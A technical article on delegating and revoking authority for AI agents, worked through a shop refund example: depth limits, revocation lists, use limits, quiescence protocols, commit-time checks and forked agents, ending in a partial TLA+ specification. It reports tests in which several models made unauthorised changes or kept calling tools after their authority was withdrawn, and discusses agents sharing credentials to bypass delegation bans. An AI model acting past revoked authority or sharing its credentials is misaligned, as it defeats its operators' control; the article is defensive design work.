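Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company that developed the prototype. The prototype's tests include several siblings competing for one balance and a demonstration of overspending with two separate stores. The company also checked the accounting rules in small models written in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions, but these checks do not prove that the code follows the models. The prototype lacks several features that the draft requires, including an explicit scope for actions. Nobody else has implemented the draft.

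### Whether to forbid further delegation

Some systems prevent recipients from delegating or limit the length of the delegation chain. SPKI, a certificate standard from 1999, has a flag that forbids further delegation. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) argues that such restrictions often make systems less secure. In Karp's example, an agent that may query and update a database has reached the maximum depth and needs a partly trusted program to run a query. Because the agent cannot delegate query-only permission, it may give the program its own credential, which also allows updates. The log then doesn't show which of them acted. Biscuit's sealed tokens could lead to the same workaround because, according to its Docs.rs page, holders cannot narrow them.

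Karp also objects that setting a depth limit requires knowing how another organisation works. A limit of three may suit D's company today but fail when the company adds a security check as an extra step. Karp would instead state a policy such as "Please do not delegate", ask anyone who departs from it for a reason, and record the exceptions.

Karp draws on consulting experience rather than measurements, and the argument concerns people who break rules to get their jobs done. An agent that can read its own credential can likewise share it. Keeping the key outside the model's reach would prevent this, but the agent could still forward another program's requests as its own. A ban on delegation therefore stops D from passing on its permission but not its authority, and a proof can establish only that the gateway accepts no chain above a certain length.

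Limiting the length of delegation chains is still worthwhile. A limit enforced at the gateway will restrain an agent that is following planted instructions, whereas a request to the agent will not. Muruaga, whose budgets include a ceiling on depth, points out that each delegation adds another place where an attacker may gain control. Longer chains also take more work to check. Schrock's draft requires the gateway to verify every link back to the root and to reject cycles and missing links. Before each payment, the gateway must also check every ancestor whose revocation would stop the agent. Without a limit, an attacker could slow the gateway down by submitting very long chains.

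These reasons support basing the depth limit on the gateway's capacity, which can be much higher than the number of steps in today's workflow. If the shop expects chains of three, it could record longer ones for review and refuse only those above 20. D's company could then add its security check without asking the shop, and an agent at the third step could still give another program a narrower permission. The shop would also need to limit the number of workers, because a depth limit does not stop C from creating thousands of direct children.

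## Bounding how long revoked authority can still be used

However narrow D's permission is, D can keep using it after C revokes the grant until notice of the revocation reaches the gateway or the gateway refuses D's token for another reason. The shop wants the gateway to stop accepting anything that relies on a revoked grant within a stated delay Δ of the revocation. The available methods differ in what determines Δ, which computers must be able to reach one another, and what happens when they cannot.

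Suppose the shop keeps its record of grants on a separate grant server, and the gateway has at best a copy. A network partition is a failure that leaves both machines running but unable to exchange messages. If a partition begins before C revokes D's grant, the gateway receives the same messages as if C had revoked nothing, so it must treat D's next request the same way in both cases. Paying may honour a revoked grant, while refusing may turn away an agent that is still authorised. No protocol can avoid this choice, but a design can set how long the gateway pays on old information before it starts to refuse.

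### Forwarders and version numbers

The forwarder that C can switch off is one of the oldest methods. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considers it impractical to find every copy of a capability, because the system would have to suspend all other activity and search every program's memory. Redell develops one alternative in which the forwarder is a link, a small piece of storage that holds the capability, and C revokes D's access by destroying the link.

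Links can also form a chain. If A gives C a link and C gives D a link to that link, either A or C can revoke D's access. C must never reuse an old link for another capability, because D's old reference would then give D access to that capability.

On one machine, destroying the link takes effect immediately. Over a network, the forwarder must be online whenever D acts, and C must be able to reach it to switch it off. If messages take at most δ seconds, D can keep using the authority for up to δ seconds after C sends the command. If a partition cuts C off from the forwarder while D can still reach it, D can keep using the authority until the partition ends.

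Redell also describes a quicker method, in which an object's owner changes the object's identifier and so invalidates every existing capability for it. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (van Renesse, Johansen and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar method that uses version numbers. Each token contains a number, and when the service raises the current number from 7 to 8, it refuses every token numbered 7. The gateway needs to store only one number, however many tokens the shop has revoked. However, raising the number for refunds would cut off A, B and C along with D. Using a separate number for each group of principals makes revocation more selective. Only the service that owns the object can raise a number, so C would have to ask the shop to do it.

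*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a separate number, called an authority epoch, for each pair of a principal and the agent that acts for it. If a request has epoch ε_q and the current epoch is Epoch_t, the rule at the gateway is

ε_q ≠ Epoch_t ⇒ Deny(q).

The epoch advances only when the pair's effective authority changes, so a matching epoch does not prove that an approval for a particular request is still valid. The gateway must check that separately. If the grant server sends each new epoch to the gateway, revocation takes at most δ while the network works. During a partition, the gateway compares D's token with an outdated epoch and accepts it.

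### What OAuth revocation leaves to the gateway

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) lets a client ask an authorization server to invalidate a token. Servers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. The server first checks that it issued the token to the client making the request, so D could give up its own token this way, but C could not revoke it. The standard leaves the manager's revocations to other mechanisms.

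A success response tells the client that the authorization server has invalidated the token, but the gateway may not know this yet. Lodderstedt and colleagues call the invalidation immediate, then acknowledge that in practice some servers may learn of it later than others. What happens at the gateway depends on the kind of token:

- A token can be a handle, a reference to data on the authorization server. The gateway must ask the server about it at every use, so the first check after the revocation fails.
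- A token can be self-contained, so that the gateway can verify it without contacting anyone. The gateway then continues to accept it until it expires, unless the authorization server sends word of the revocation. RFC 7009 does not specify how to do that.

Revoking a refresh token may also leave existing access tokens working. A server that supports access-token revocation should invalidate them too, but Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that they remain valid on servers without that support. A vendor's claim to implement RFC 7009 therefore does not establish Δ at the gateway.

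If the gateway checks with the server at each use, the server's answer can be out of date by at most the time it takes to arrive, so the bound is δ. But every refund must wait for the check, and the gateway must refuse everyone during a partition. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases because network access is widely available.

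A revocation list needs less communication. The grant server regularly publishes a signed, dated list of revoked tokens, and the gateway checks requests against its latest copy. The gateway must also refuse all requests when its copy is more than *a* seconds old. Every list published after a revocation includes the revoked token, so *a* seconds after D's token is revoked, the gateway either has a list that includes it or refuses all requests. The revoked token can therefore be used for at most *a* seconds, even during a partition. Without the age limit, the gateway could keep using an old list for as long as the partition lasted.

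*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* also proposes publishing a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents the set of valid tokens. Each token includes evidence that it belongs to the set, and this evidence fails once the server removes the token. The gateway still needs a recent accumulator value, so the same age limit applies.

### Expiry and heartbeats

Short expiry puts the time limit in the token. If tokens last L seconds and the issuer refuses to renew a revoked one, D can keep using it for at most L seconds after revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* gives five minutes as an example. The gateway needs only a clock to enforce the limit, and any error in that clock adds to the bound. D must reach the issuer once every L seconds, so during a network partition D eventually loses access even if its grant is still valid.

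The bound can grow along a chain of delegations. Suppose the manager revokes C's grant just after C has renewed its five-minute token. Nearly five minutes later, C presents that token to D's company's server, which has not been notified of the revocation and issues D a new five-minute token. D can then act for almost ten minutes after the revocation, and each further exchange can add another five. To prevent this, a server must never issue a token that expires later than the one it was derived from. Macaroons meet this condition automatically, because D's macaroon contains every restriction on C's, including its expiry time.

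Heartbeat schemes require a delegator to prove periodically that it is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such scheme for parent and child agents, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. Under assumptions about timing and keys, it limits the "zombie window", the time for which a child's credential can outlive its parent. In the shop, the gateway might accept D's request only if it comes with a message that C signed in the last w seconds. If someone shuts C down, D loses access within w seconds even if nobody sends a revocation.

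However, a crash or a delayed message also stops D, even though nobody has revoked its grant. Heartbeats from C give no protection if an attacker controls C and keeps sending them. The grant server could issue the heartbeats instead and stop when the manager revokes the grant.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that expiry and heartbeats limit how long revoked authority can be used only if three conditions hold: every use passes through an enforcement point, the limits cover derived credentials, and they cover operations already accepted. The table below assumes the first two conditions and excludes work that the gateway accepted before the revocation.

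| Method | What must be reachable | During a partition | Longest use after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | The forwarder, at every use and when C revokes | D continues if only C is cut off | δ; no limit in a partition |
| Version number or epoch | The gateway, whenever the number changes | The gateway accepts outdated tokens | δ; no limit in a partition |
| Revocation list with an age limit | The list, at least once every a seconds | The gateway refuses everyone once its list is too old | a |
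| Short expiry | The issuer, once per lifetime | Valid agents lose access when their tokens expire | L |
| Heartbeat | The sender, at least once every w seconds | Agents without a recent heartbeat lose access | w |
| Check at each use | The grant server, at every use | The gateway refuses everyone | δ |
| Use limit | The issuer, once every n uses | Each agent stops after its remaining uses | n operations; no time limit |

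The shop can combine these methods. For instance, it could send new epochs to the gateway for fast revocation and make tokens expire after five minutes in case a message does not arrive.

### Counting operations instead of seconds

A fast agent can perform many operations during even a short delay in revocation. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore compares revocation methods by the number of unauthorised operations they permit. The paper develops South's proposal for use limits, made for the OpenID Foundation. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity-management software.

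Suppose an agent performs v operations per tick, the unit of time in Parakhin's simulations. The bounds follow from how the agent loses access:

- With expiry, the agent may have just received a credential that lasts L ticks. It can perform v·L operations before the credential expires.
- With a push notice, the server announces the revocation and the message takes δ ticks to arrive. The agent can perform v·δ operations in that time.
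- With a check every c ticks, the last successful check may have happened just before the revocation. The next starts up to c ticks later and takes δ ticks, so the bound is v·(c + δ).
- With a use limit of n, the agent must renew its credential after n operations, and the server refuses to renew it after a revocation. If the agent has already performed k operations, n − k remain, which is at most n. The speed v does not appear in this bound.

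Parakhin simulates a sales agent that performs 100 operations per tick and loses its authority at tick 0, just as its credential begins.

| Method | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Push notice with a delay of 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Check every 23 ticks | 100 × (23 + 1) | 2,400 |
| Use limit of 50 | 50 | 50 |

The periodic check uses a delay of one tick, although the scenario specifies five. With five, the formula gives 2,800.

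The simulated counts match the formulas exactly in all ten runs, but this scenario has no randomness and the simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas. The match shows that the program implements the model, but it provides no evidence about how long real revocations take.

The 120-fold difference between expiry and the use limit also depends on the chosen settings. At 100 operations per tick, a credential that expired after half a tick would also allow only 50 operations and would need renewing just as often. The use limit adds protection when the agent's speed is unknown or suddenly increases.

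Frequent renewal also adds overhead, which Parakhin puts at 2 per cent for n = 50 because one operation in 50 triggers a renewal. But this agent uses its 50 operations in half a tick. If it waited one tick for each renewal, as Parakhin's calculation assumes, it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting. It could renew early instead, but it would then sometimes hold two credentials and could perform up to 100 operations after a revocation.

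More broadly, Parakhin claims that revocation resembles cache coherence, the problem of keeping processors from using outdated local copies of memory. In this analogy, a token is a local copy of a permission, and the four states of MESI, a standard coherence protocol, correspond to four states of a credential: able to delegate, held by one agent, shared and revoked. Parakhin only sketches a proof that this mapping preserves the transitions between states and leaves a TLA+ model to future work.

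The model also allows only one agent at a time to hold a capability in the state that permits delegation. In the shop, A, B and C can all delegate refunds, so each grant would have to count as a separate capability. Parakhin acknowledges that expiry and use limits have no counterpart in MESI. The bounds do not depend on the mapping to MESI, however, because the counting arguments establish them without it.

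### Where a use limit fails

A use limit sets no deadline, so an agent that acts once an hour can keep using a revoked 50-use credential for 50 hours. Another of Parakhin's simulations shows the effect of slower agents. In it, a bank revoked the authority of a chain of three agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in each tick. With a limit of 60 uses, the agents performed 32.3 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 29.9 under expiry and 14.9 with push notices. The longest period of use after revocation averaged 37 ticks under the use limit and 20 under expiry.

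Adding an expiry time to the same credential fixes this. After a revocation, the agent can perform at most

min(n, v·L)

operations, and none after L. With n = 50 and a lifetime of one hour, the hourly agent can act only about once more. The simulated sales agent would still be limited to 50 operations if its 50-use credential also expired after 60 ticks. Parakhin recommends that agents performing more than about ten operations per second should not hold time-limited credentials. That is sensible for credentials whose only limit is time, but removing the time limit would bring back the 50-hour problem whenever an agent slowed down.

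Even when credentials expire, the total number of operations that agents can perform after revocation grows with the number of agents. If C has m workers and each has its own credential for n uses, they can perform m × n operations after the manager revokes all their authority. Ten workers with 50 uses each could issue 500 refunds. Parakhin states that the bound applies to each capability separately. To limit the total to n, the shop must treat the n uses as a budget shared by all the workers, as it would C's refund money.

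The bound also requires a trustworthy counter. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent requests a renewal when its own count reaches zero. An agent controlled by an attacker could ignore the count and keep presenting the credential, so the gateway must do the counting. If the shop has three gateways with separate counters, a copied credential could provide n uses at each, or 3n in total. The gateways could share a counter, but they would then need to contact it at every use, and they could just as easily check whether the shop had revoked the grant. Giving each gateway a fixed share of the n uses avoids this communication.

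A limit on the number of operations also does not limit the harm each one can do. Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the n most damaging operations. At the shop, 50 refunds of $500 each would cost $25,000.

A use limit is most useful to the shop as a fallback. The gateway could check with the grant server before each refund. If a partition prevented this, the gateway could accept only tokens issued in the last five minutes and allow at most ten refunds per token. If D had a single token and the gateway counted its uses, then after a revocation during the partition D could pay out at most 5,000 dollars, and only for five minutes.

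### Zanzibar's consistency tokens

A permission system that keeps copies of its data around the world needs a rule for how recent the data must be for each check. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system keeps copies in more than 30 locations. Using the latest data for every check would require slow communication between regions, so the system answers most checks from a nearby copy that may be slightly out of date.

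Suppose the manager removes D's access to a document of customer notes and then asks C to add new notes. If Zanzibar checked D's next request against permissions from before the removal, D could read notes that C wrote after D had lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar prevents it with a consistency token called a zookie:

1. The manager removes D's access, and Zanzibar records the change with the timestamp T₁.
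2. When C saves the new notes, the application asks Zanzibar whether C may do so. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie that encodes a later timestamp, T₂.
3. The application stores the zookie together with the new notes, in one indivisible operation.
4. When D tries to read the notes, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use permissions at least as recent as T₂. These include the removal, so Zanzibar refuses.

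This depends on T₂ being later than T₁ even if different machines process the two changes. Zanzibar stores its data in Spanner, a Google database whose timestamps follow the order of cause and effect.

The zookie lets Zanzibar use old data when that is safe and newer data otherwise. Pang and colleagues separate checks by the age of their zookies. A regional copy can usually answer a check whose zookie is more than ten seconds old, while a check with a newer zookie often requires communication with another region. Checks with the older zookies are about 100 times as common. During a network partition, a region could still answer any check for which its copy was recent enough, but it would have to delay or refuse the others.

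Zookies guarantee the order of events but set no deadline for revocation. If nobody edits the notes after the manager removes D's access, the stored zookie is older than the removal, and D may still be able to read the old notes for a while. Zanzibar adjusts how old its data may be by default according to measured performance, so this default does not provide a fixed Δ. AuthZed's permission system, SpiceDB, has an equivalent called a ZedToken. AuthZed recommends storing a new token whenever access or content changes, so that later checks using the new token take the removal into account.

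Unlike a document, a refund has no earlier version from which to take a zookie. The manager's revocation produces one, but sending it to the gateway is no easier than sending notice of the revocation itself. A refund is more like C saving new notes, which Zanzibar always checks against the latest permissions. If the gateway checks every refund this way, each one takes longer, and the gateway must refuse refunds whenever it cannot reach the latest data.

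## Stopping work already in progress when authority is revoked

When authority is revoked, a gateway that checks every new request against the latest grants may already have approved refunds that are still unpaid. Suppose the gateway approves a $400 refund for one of A's returns at 11:58 and gives C a payment order for it. C puts the order in a job queue at D's company, where a worker can present it for payment at any time. The gateway pays these orders without checking authority again. At noon the manager withdraws A's authority. The shop's software cancels the task, revokes the token C was using for A's returns and stops the process that was handling them. All three steps succeed, but at 12:05 the worker presents the order and the gateway pays it.

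### Why cancellation does not prove that work has stopped

MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another, both let a client cancel a long-running task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* reports that the Tasks extension to MCP, in a draft dated 28 July 2026, treats cancellation as a change to the task's recorded state that takes effect eventually, and that version 1.0.0 of A2A specifies an attempt to cancel. Neither protocol guarantees that all the underlying work has stopped. The paper describes this as reasonable because the remote service may no longer be able to stop the work when the request arrives.

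Each of the shop's signals is accurate but covers only part of the work.

| Signal | What it establishes | What could still cause a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation | The remote service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Subtasks, queued orders and messages already passed on |
| Exited process | One process has ended | Jobs, timers and credentials it left on other machines |
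| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it and work approved earlier |
| Empty queue at one company | That company has no outstanding work | A message on its way to another company |

Stopping everything C is doing would prevent the late refund, but it would also stop the billing refunds that B still authorises.

### Retiring one source of authority

The same paper proposes a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn source of authority can cause no further effects, a condition it calls root-scoped quiescence. A root in this protocol is a recorded grant rather than a person, so the shop would register the manager's grants to A and B as two roots. Each root has an epoch number. Withdrawing A's authority then takes six steps:

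1. **Retire the epoch.** A permanent ledger marks A's current epoch, say 7, as retired and moves to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of every service, queue and payment point that work under A's grant could reach, and another of every message in transit under that grant. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate anything under epoch 7, but the 11:58 payment order still works.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Every task, credential, timer, queued message and payment order carries a record of the grants that could justify it and the one it actually uses. The 11:58 order uses A's.
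3. **Fence each provider.** Each provider writes a fence into the same log as the effects it accepts, and afterwards refuses anything that relies on epoch 7. If the worker presents the order before the gateway installs its fence, the gateway pays and must later issue a receipt showing that the payment came first.
4. **Account for every message.** Each message between providers has a unique identifier and must reach exactly one outcome: a listed task accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires.
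5. **Rebind work that has other support.** If B's grant alone would justify a task, the ledger can switch the task to B's grant.
6. **Combine the evidence.** Each provider signs a statement of its fence, its receipts and its outstanding work, and a verifier combines the statements into a verdict.

The fence in step 3 makes it unnecessary to compare clocks at different companies. If the gateway accepts a payment k that relies on the retired epoch, k must come before the fence in the gateway's own log, whether or not the gateway's clock agrees with the ledger's.

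Rebinding must repeat the authorisation decision, keep the operation and its limits unchanged, and replace the old grant in a single transaction, so that an agent cannot keep a task running just by relabelling it. The shop would still have to decide what B's grant covers. If the manager withdrew A's authority because A was approving absurd returns, the shop would still pay those refunds if it rebound them to B's general permission. It could prevent this by requiring B to approve each return before rebinding.

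The verifier returns "not quiescent" if it finds a task, message or payment that breaks the conditions, even if other evidence is missing. If it finds none but some evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". It returns "quiescent" only when every listed provider has supplied complete evidence. Waiting longer never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent".

### Why two empty queues are not enough

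Suppose the shop's server sends the payment order to D's company, then checks its outgoing queue and reports it empty. Before the message arrives, D's company checks its incoming queue and reports that it is empty too. Both reports are true, but the refund is still on its way. The reports would be identical if D's company were about to refuse the message, so no verifier could distinguish the two cases from the reports alone.

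The protocol therefore requires three sets of identifiers to be equal:

messages sent = messages listed when the epoch was retired = messages with a final outcome.

Comparing totals would be weaker, because a duplicate acknowledgement of one message could hide the loss of another.

Dijkstra and Scholten published an algorithm in 1980 for detecting when a distributed computation has finished. Detecting when A's authority has gone requires a different test, because C may still be busy with B's refunds after that point. Every process may also be idle while a timer set for six o'clock can still start a refund under A's grant.

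### What the quiescence proof assumes

The main theorem covers payments that relied on the retired epoch. If the verifier returns "quiescent", every such payment that was still open when the ledger retired the epoch, or that a provider accepted afterwards, came before that provider's fence and has a receipt. No listed provider will accept another. In the proof, any later payment would have to come after the fence in some provider's log, and the provider refuses such payments. A message could not bring in unlisted work, because every message has a final outcome. Nobody could obtain new authority under the old epoch, because the ledger no longer issues it.

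This argument needs nine assumptions, several of which are demanding:

- All issuing and delegation goes through the ledger, and a retired epoch stays retired after a crash.
- The list of providers, payment points and message channels is complete.
- Every task and message carries an accurate record of the grant it uses.
- Every provider enforces its fence and reports everything it accepted beforehand.
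- Every message under the old epoch was sent, and recorded, before the ledger retired the epoch, and has exactly one outcome.
- Nobody can forge records, rebinding happens in a single step, and recovery from a crash never removes a fence.

The requirements on delegation and messages together seem to rule out offline delegation, so D could pass a macaroon to E only if D registered the handover with the ledger.

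The verifier will eventually return "quiescent" under two further assumptions, that providers eventually answer and that only finitely many tasks and messages are outstanding. Without these assumptions, a network failure could delay the verdict indefinitely but could not produce a false one.

The paper also proves that some providers make a reliable verdict impossible. Suppose D's company will neither list its outstanding jobs nor install a fence. An outside verifier then receives the same evidence whether the company has no jobs left or has one delayed job that can still cause a refund. A verdict of "quiescent" would be wrong if the delayed job exists, so "indeterminate" is the only safe verdict, even when no jobs remain and however many other providers cooperate. A shop that needs a definite answer should therefore obtain the right to a list or a fence before it delegates, or make sure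 that every payment from D passes through a fence the shop controls.

### What the 17 quiescence tests covered

The tests ran on one machine, with a ledger stored in a file, a worker in a separate process and harmless records in place of payments. They used no MCP, A2A or payment service. All 17 cases gave the outcomes specified in advance.

The most informative cases used the same late effect, which the worker had scheduled before anyone intervened. In both cases with cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the request but the effect still went through. It also went through in the one case that retired the epoch without a fence. When the epoch was retired and the fence was in place, the system refused the effect in both cases. It also refused the effect after a restart, and when a process tried to act on a copy of the ledger it had opened before the retirement. The fence therefore stopped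 the effect, as the theory predicts.

Six of the 17 cases ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The other six tested cancellation alone or attempts to misuse the records, such as reopening a finished message.

A separately written checker accepted all 17 records of these runs and rejected all 44 altered records, which contained changes such as moving the sending of a message to after the retirement. The alterations included recalculated hashes, so a simple integrity check would have missed them. These results are good evidence that the prototype follows its own rules in these cases, but they do not show that any real provider could meet the assumptions.

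### Checking authority at the moment of commit

The gateway would have refused the worker's payment at 12:05 if it had checked A's grant again at that moment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, turns this idea into a rule called commit-time authorisation. The service that carries out an effect must find a complete, currently valid justification in the same indivisible step as the effect itself. A justification has five parts: a live grant, the current facts on which the approval depended, any completed prerequisites, an exact match between the approved effect and the requested one, and a route to execution that nobody has cancelled. For a set 𝒞 of candidate justifications and a current state and request x, the rule is

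commit only if there is some J in 𝒞 such that Valid(x, J).

All five parts must come from the same justification. Suppose A approves a refund when the order record is at version 7, and the customer then changes the order, creating version 8. B approves the refund at version 8 but then withdraws its approval. A's approval is still live and version 8 is current, so a gateway that checked the parts separately would issue the refund, even though no live approval covers version 8. To prevent this, every signed claim must identify its justification.

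Queued actions have caused this kind of failure in deployed software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the product later did. In one of them, the agent product OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which still leaves a gap between the check and the action.

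#### When approvals and payments are in separate databases

If grants and payments are stored in the same database, it can check a grant and record a payment in a single transaction. If another service holds the grants, that service can issue a reservation, which is a single-use permission for one exact refund, valid for τ seconds. The gateway marks the reservation as used in the same transaction that records the payment. If each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. A reservation can remain usable after its grant is revoked, so a payment can still happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the revocation.

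The reservation can last less than a second. In tests with 16 workers acting on different records and the two services on separate cloud machines, 96.75 per cent of operations finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and all finished within 300. When all 16 workers acted on the same record, only one in 16 operations succeeded, however long the reservation lasted, because the first change made the other reservations outdated. If the shop tied every refund to a single record of the remaining budget, its workers would obstruct one another in the same way.

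#### What the Lean proof covers

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to check 139 theorems about a model of these rules. The central theorem assumes that every protected effect passes through the check and that every commit is one indivisible step. Under these assumptions, any sequence of events produces a log in which each effect had a complete, valid justification when it was committed. Another theorem shows that a reservation works only once and only for the effect it names. Lean also checks counterexamples that show why the assumptions matter. For example, a service that acts on an earlier decision after a revocation can commit an unauthorised effect.

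The proof does not establish that the Python services behave like the model, that the cryptography is secure, or that the services recover correctly from a crash. It assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact. The theorem that rules out combining A's approval with B's order version also requires honest issuers and unique identifiers for the justifications. It does not apply to the two prototypes with separate approval services, because they do not meet all of its conditions.

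#### How agents behaved after losing authority

In a test of five models on simulated service tasks, the instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Midway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change to complete 25 of 36 tasks without notice of this, but only one with notice. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, notices reduced the number only from 26 to 15, and in 12 of those 15 cases the model had sent the change before the notice could arrive. Notifying an agent of a revocation is therefore worthwhile, but the revocation can always come after the agent's last check.

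In LangChain, a framework for building agents, the model had no opportunity to notice an owner's intervention. The software showed it the current state, waited for a person's approval, then made the change without rechecking the state. All 28 changes that followed an intervention went through without authority. In matched runs, a check at the moment of commit stopped all 28. The check and the scoring used the same definition of authority, so this result follows by design, but it shows that the check can be added to an existing framework.

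For a shop with a single gateway, checking at commit is simpler than the quiescence protocol because the gateway rejects the late refund without anyone finding the queue it came from. However, the manager cannot learn from the check whether any refunds are still waiting, and the check offers no protection at a provider that omits it. The two methods work well together because a provider can use the commit-time check as its fence.

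### When a revocation counts as complete

A large shop might have several gateways, all of which must learn of a revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sender queues a notice.
- C2: a receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- C3: that server stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing the revoked authority and returns a receipt.
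- C5: no protected effect commits during a stated observation period.

They count a revocation as complete only if C0 holds and every gateway satisfies C4 and C5. Evidence that stops at C3 cannot establish this. For example, if the connection to a gateway fails after the receiving server stores the notice, that gateway still accepts requests, but the evidence up to C3 is the same as if the connection had held.

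Liu and colleagues tested this failure on 16 cloud machines. Two receiving servers each passed revocations to four gateways, and the experimenters blocked one server's connection to its four. That server acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, in each of 30 repetitions. A second full run on newly created machines gave the same result. When the connection was working, no call succeeded. The share of calls allowed, 49.78 per cent, follows from how the experimenters assigned the calls, so it does not measure how often such failures happen in practice.

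In a further test, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could respond to refusals. When revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent succeeded in only four of its 60 task runs, so the test shows what an agent can still do after a failed revocation but not what a competent one would typically do.

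The experiments also show why a second delivery channel may not repair the fault. Keycloak, the identity server in these tests, can push notices to a receiving server or let that server collect them. Once the receiving server acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending, so the server cannot collect it later. A repair mechanism should therefore respond to missing receipts from gateways rather than missing acknowledgements from servers.

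Liu and colleagues' monitor reports a revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated, and a late receipt never erases a violation. They compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight cases, and the revocation was complete in only one. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false reports of completion, and treating C4 as completion gave five. The monitor gave none, but Liu and colleagues designed the cases themselves and made the comparison afterwards.

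The monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period registered in advance. If the shop watches for ten minutes while a refund waits for the six o'clock batch, the monitor can report completion and the refund can still go out afterwards. The quiescence protocol would have to account for that refund before returning "quiescent". The monitor can also be stricter than the protocol. If the gateway pays a refund after the manager's revocation but before its fence, the quiescence protocol accepts the payment with a receipt, but a monitor whose observation period began at the revocation reports a violation. A contract or vendor that calls revocation "complete" should state which definition it uses.

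### Forked, replaced and restored agents

C may have been copied, updated or restored from a backup before the manager revokes its authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* covers agents that edit their own code, split into several versions or return to an earlier one. Checking each new version separately is not enough, because two copies of C could each inherit its whole remaining budget and together overspend it, just as several workers can when each has C's full ceiling.

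The paper gives each version, or generation, an identity that includes its parent and a new sequence number. Two generations with identical code therefore remain distinct. A ledger outside the agents applies different rules to each kind of change:

- **Replacement.** One transaction stops the old generation and activates the new one. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both able to issue refunds.
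- **Forking.** The parent stops, and its children's budgets may add up to no more than the parent had left.
- **Rollback.** Restoring old code creates a new generation, which needs fresh approval. Money the agent has already spent stays spent.

Suppose the manager gave C 1,000 dollars and C has spent 600. If an engineer restores C from a backup made before it spent anything, the restored agent can receive at most 400. For each original grant, the ledger maintains the condition

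total already spent + total left to all active generations ≤ amount granted.

To handle revocation, each generation g carries a set of markers, A(g), that identifies the original grant, all its ancestors and itself. A child's set contains everything in its parent's set plus one new marker. The ledger also keeps a permanent set, Cut, of revoked markers, and g may act only if

A(g) ∩ Cut = ∅.

If the manager revokes C, C's marker enters Cut, and every descendant of C loses authority at its next request, even if it was offline during the revocation or starts later. Replacing C without revoking it does not put its marker in Cut, so C's successor can continue. A revoked lineage can resume only under a new, independent grant, and only when no other generation in the population is active. The new grant does not erase the old revocations.

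For these rules to prevent a restored agent from recovering authority, the ledger itself must not be restored to an earlier state, every generation must have one registered parent, and every protected effect must pass through the ledger's checks. The model does not cover merging two versions of an agent into one.

The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test decisions, each run in two ways, and a separate checker rejected all 28 altered records of those runs. The prototype does not authenticate callers, so a real system would have to add that. It also forbids two active generations from holding the same kind of permission. This means two copies of C could not both hold a general "refunds" permission, and the shop would have to divide it, for example by region, before using a fork to share the work.

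### Payments already made

None of these methods reverses a refund the gateway has already paid. The quiescence protocol records a payment made before the fence and leaves any recovery to a separate process. Checking at commit cannot undo effects committed while the grant was valid or retrieve information an agent has already disclosed. Restoring an agent to an earlier version also does not recover the money it spent.

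Recovering money is a new action that needs its own authority. C cannot use A's retired grant to reclaim a refund, so the manager must authorise someone to do it. The attempt may fail if the customer has emptied the account. The receipts from the quiescence protocol would at least show which payments to pursue, namely those the gateway made between the manager's decision and the fence.

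## Model checking a delegation and revocation protocol

The notice that revokes A's grant and the message in which C delegates to D travel separately, so either can reach the gateway first. A model checker tries every order the model allows, so it is good at finding such races.

Engineers often write such models in TLA+ and check them with the model checker TLC. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes the main parts of a TLA+ specification: an initial condition called Init, a relation called Next that determines which steps are possible, and invariants.

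### A specification for the shop

The specification below illustrates the method and does not come from a real system. It covers only the authority that stems from the manager's grant to A. B's grant would need a second copy with its own numbers.

```
VARIABLES grants, epoch, fence, msgs, effects

Init ==
  /\ grants  = {[to |-> "A", ep |-> 1], [to |-> "C", ep |-> 1]}
  /\ epoch   = 1
  /\ fence   = 1
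  /\ msgs    = {}
  /\ effects = {}
```

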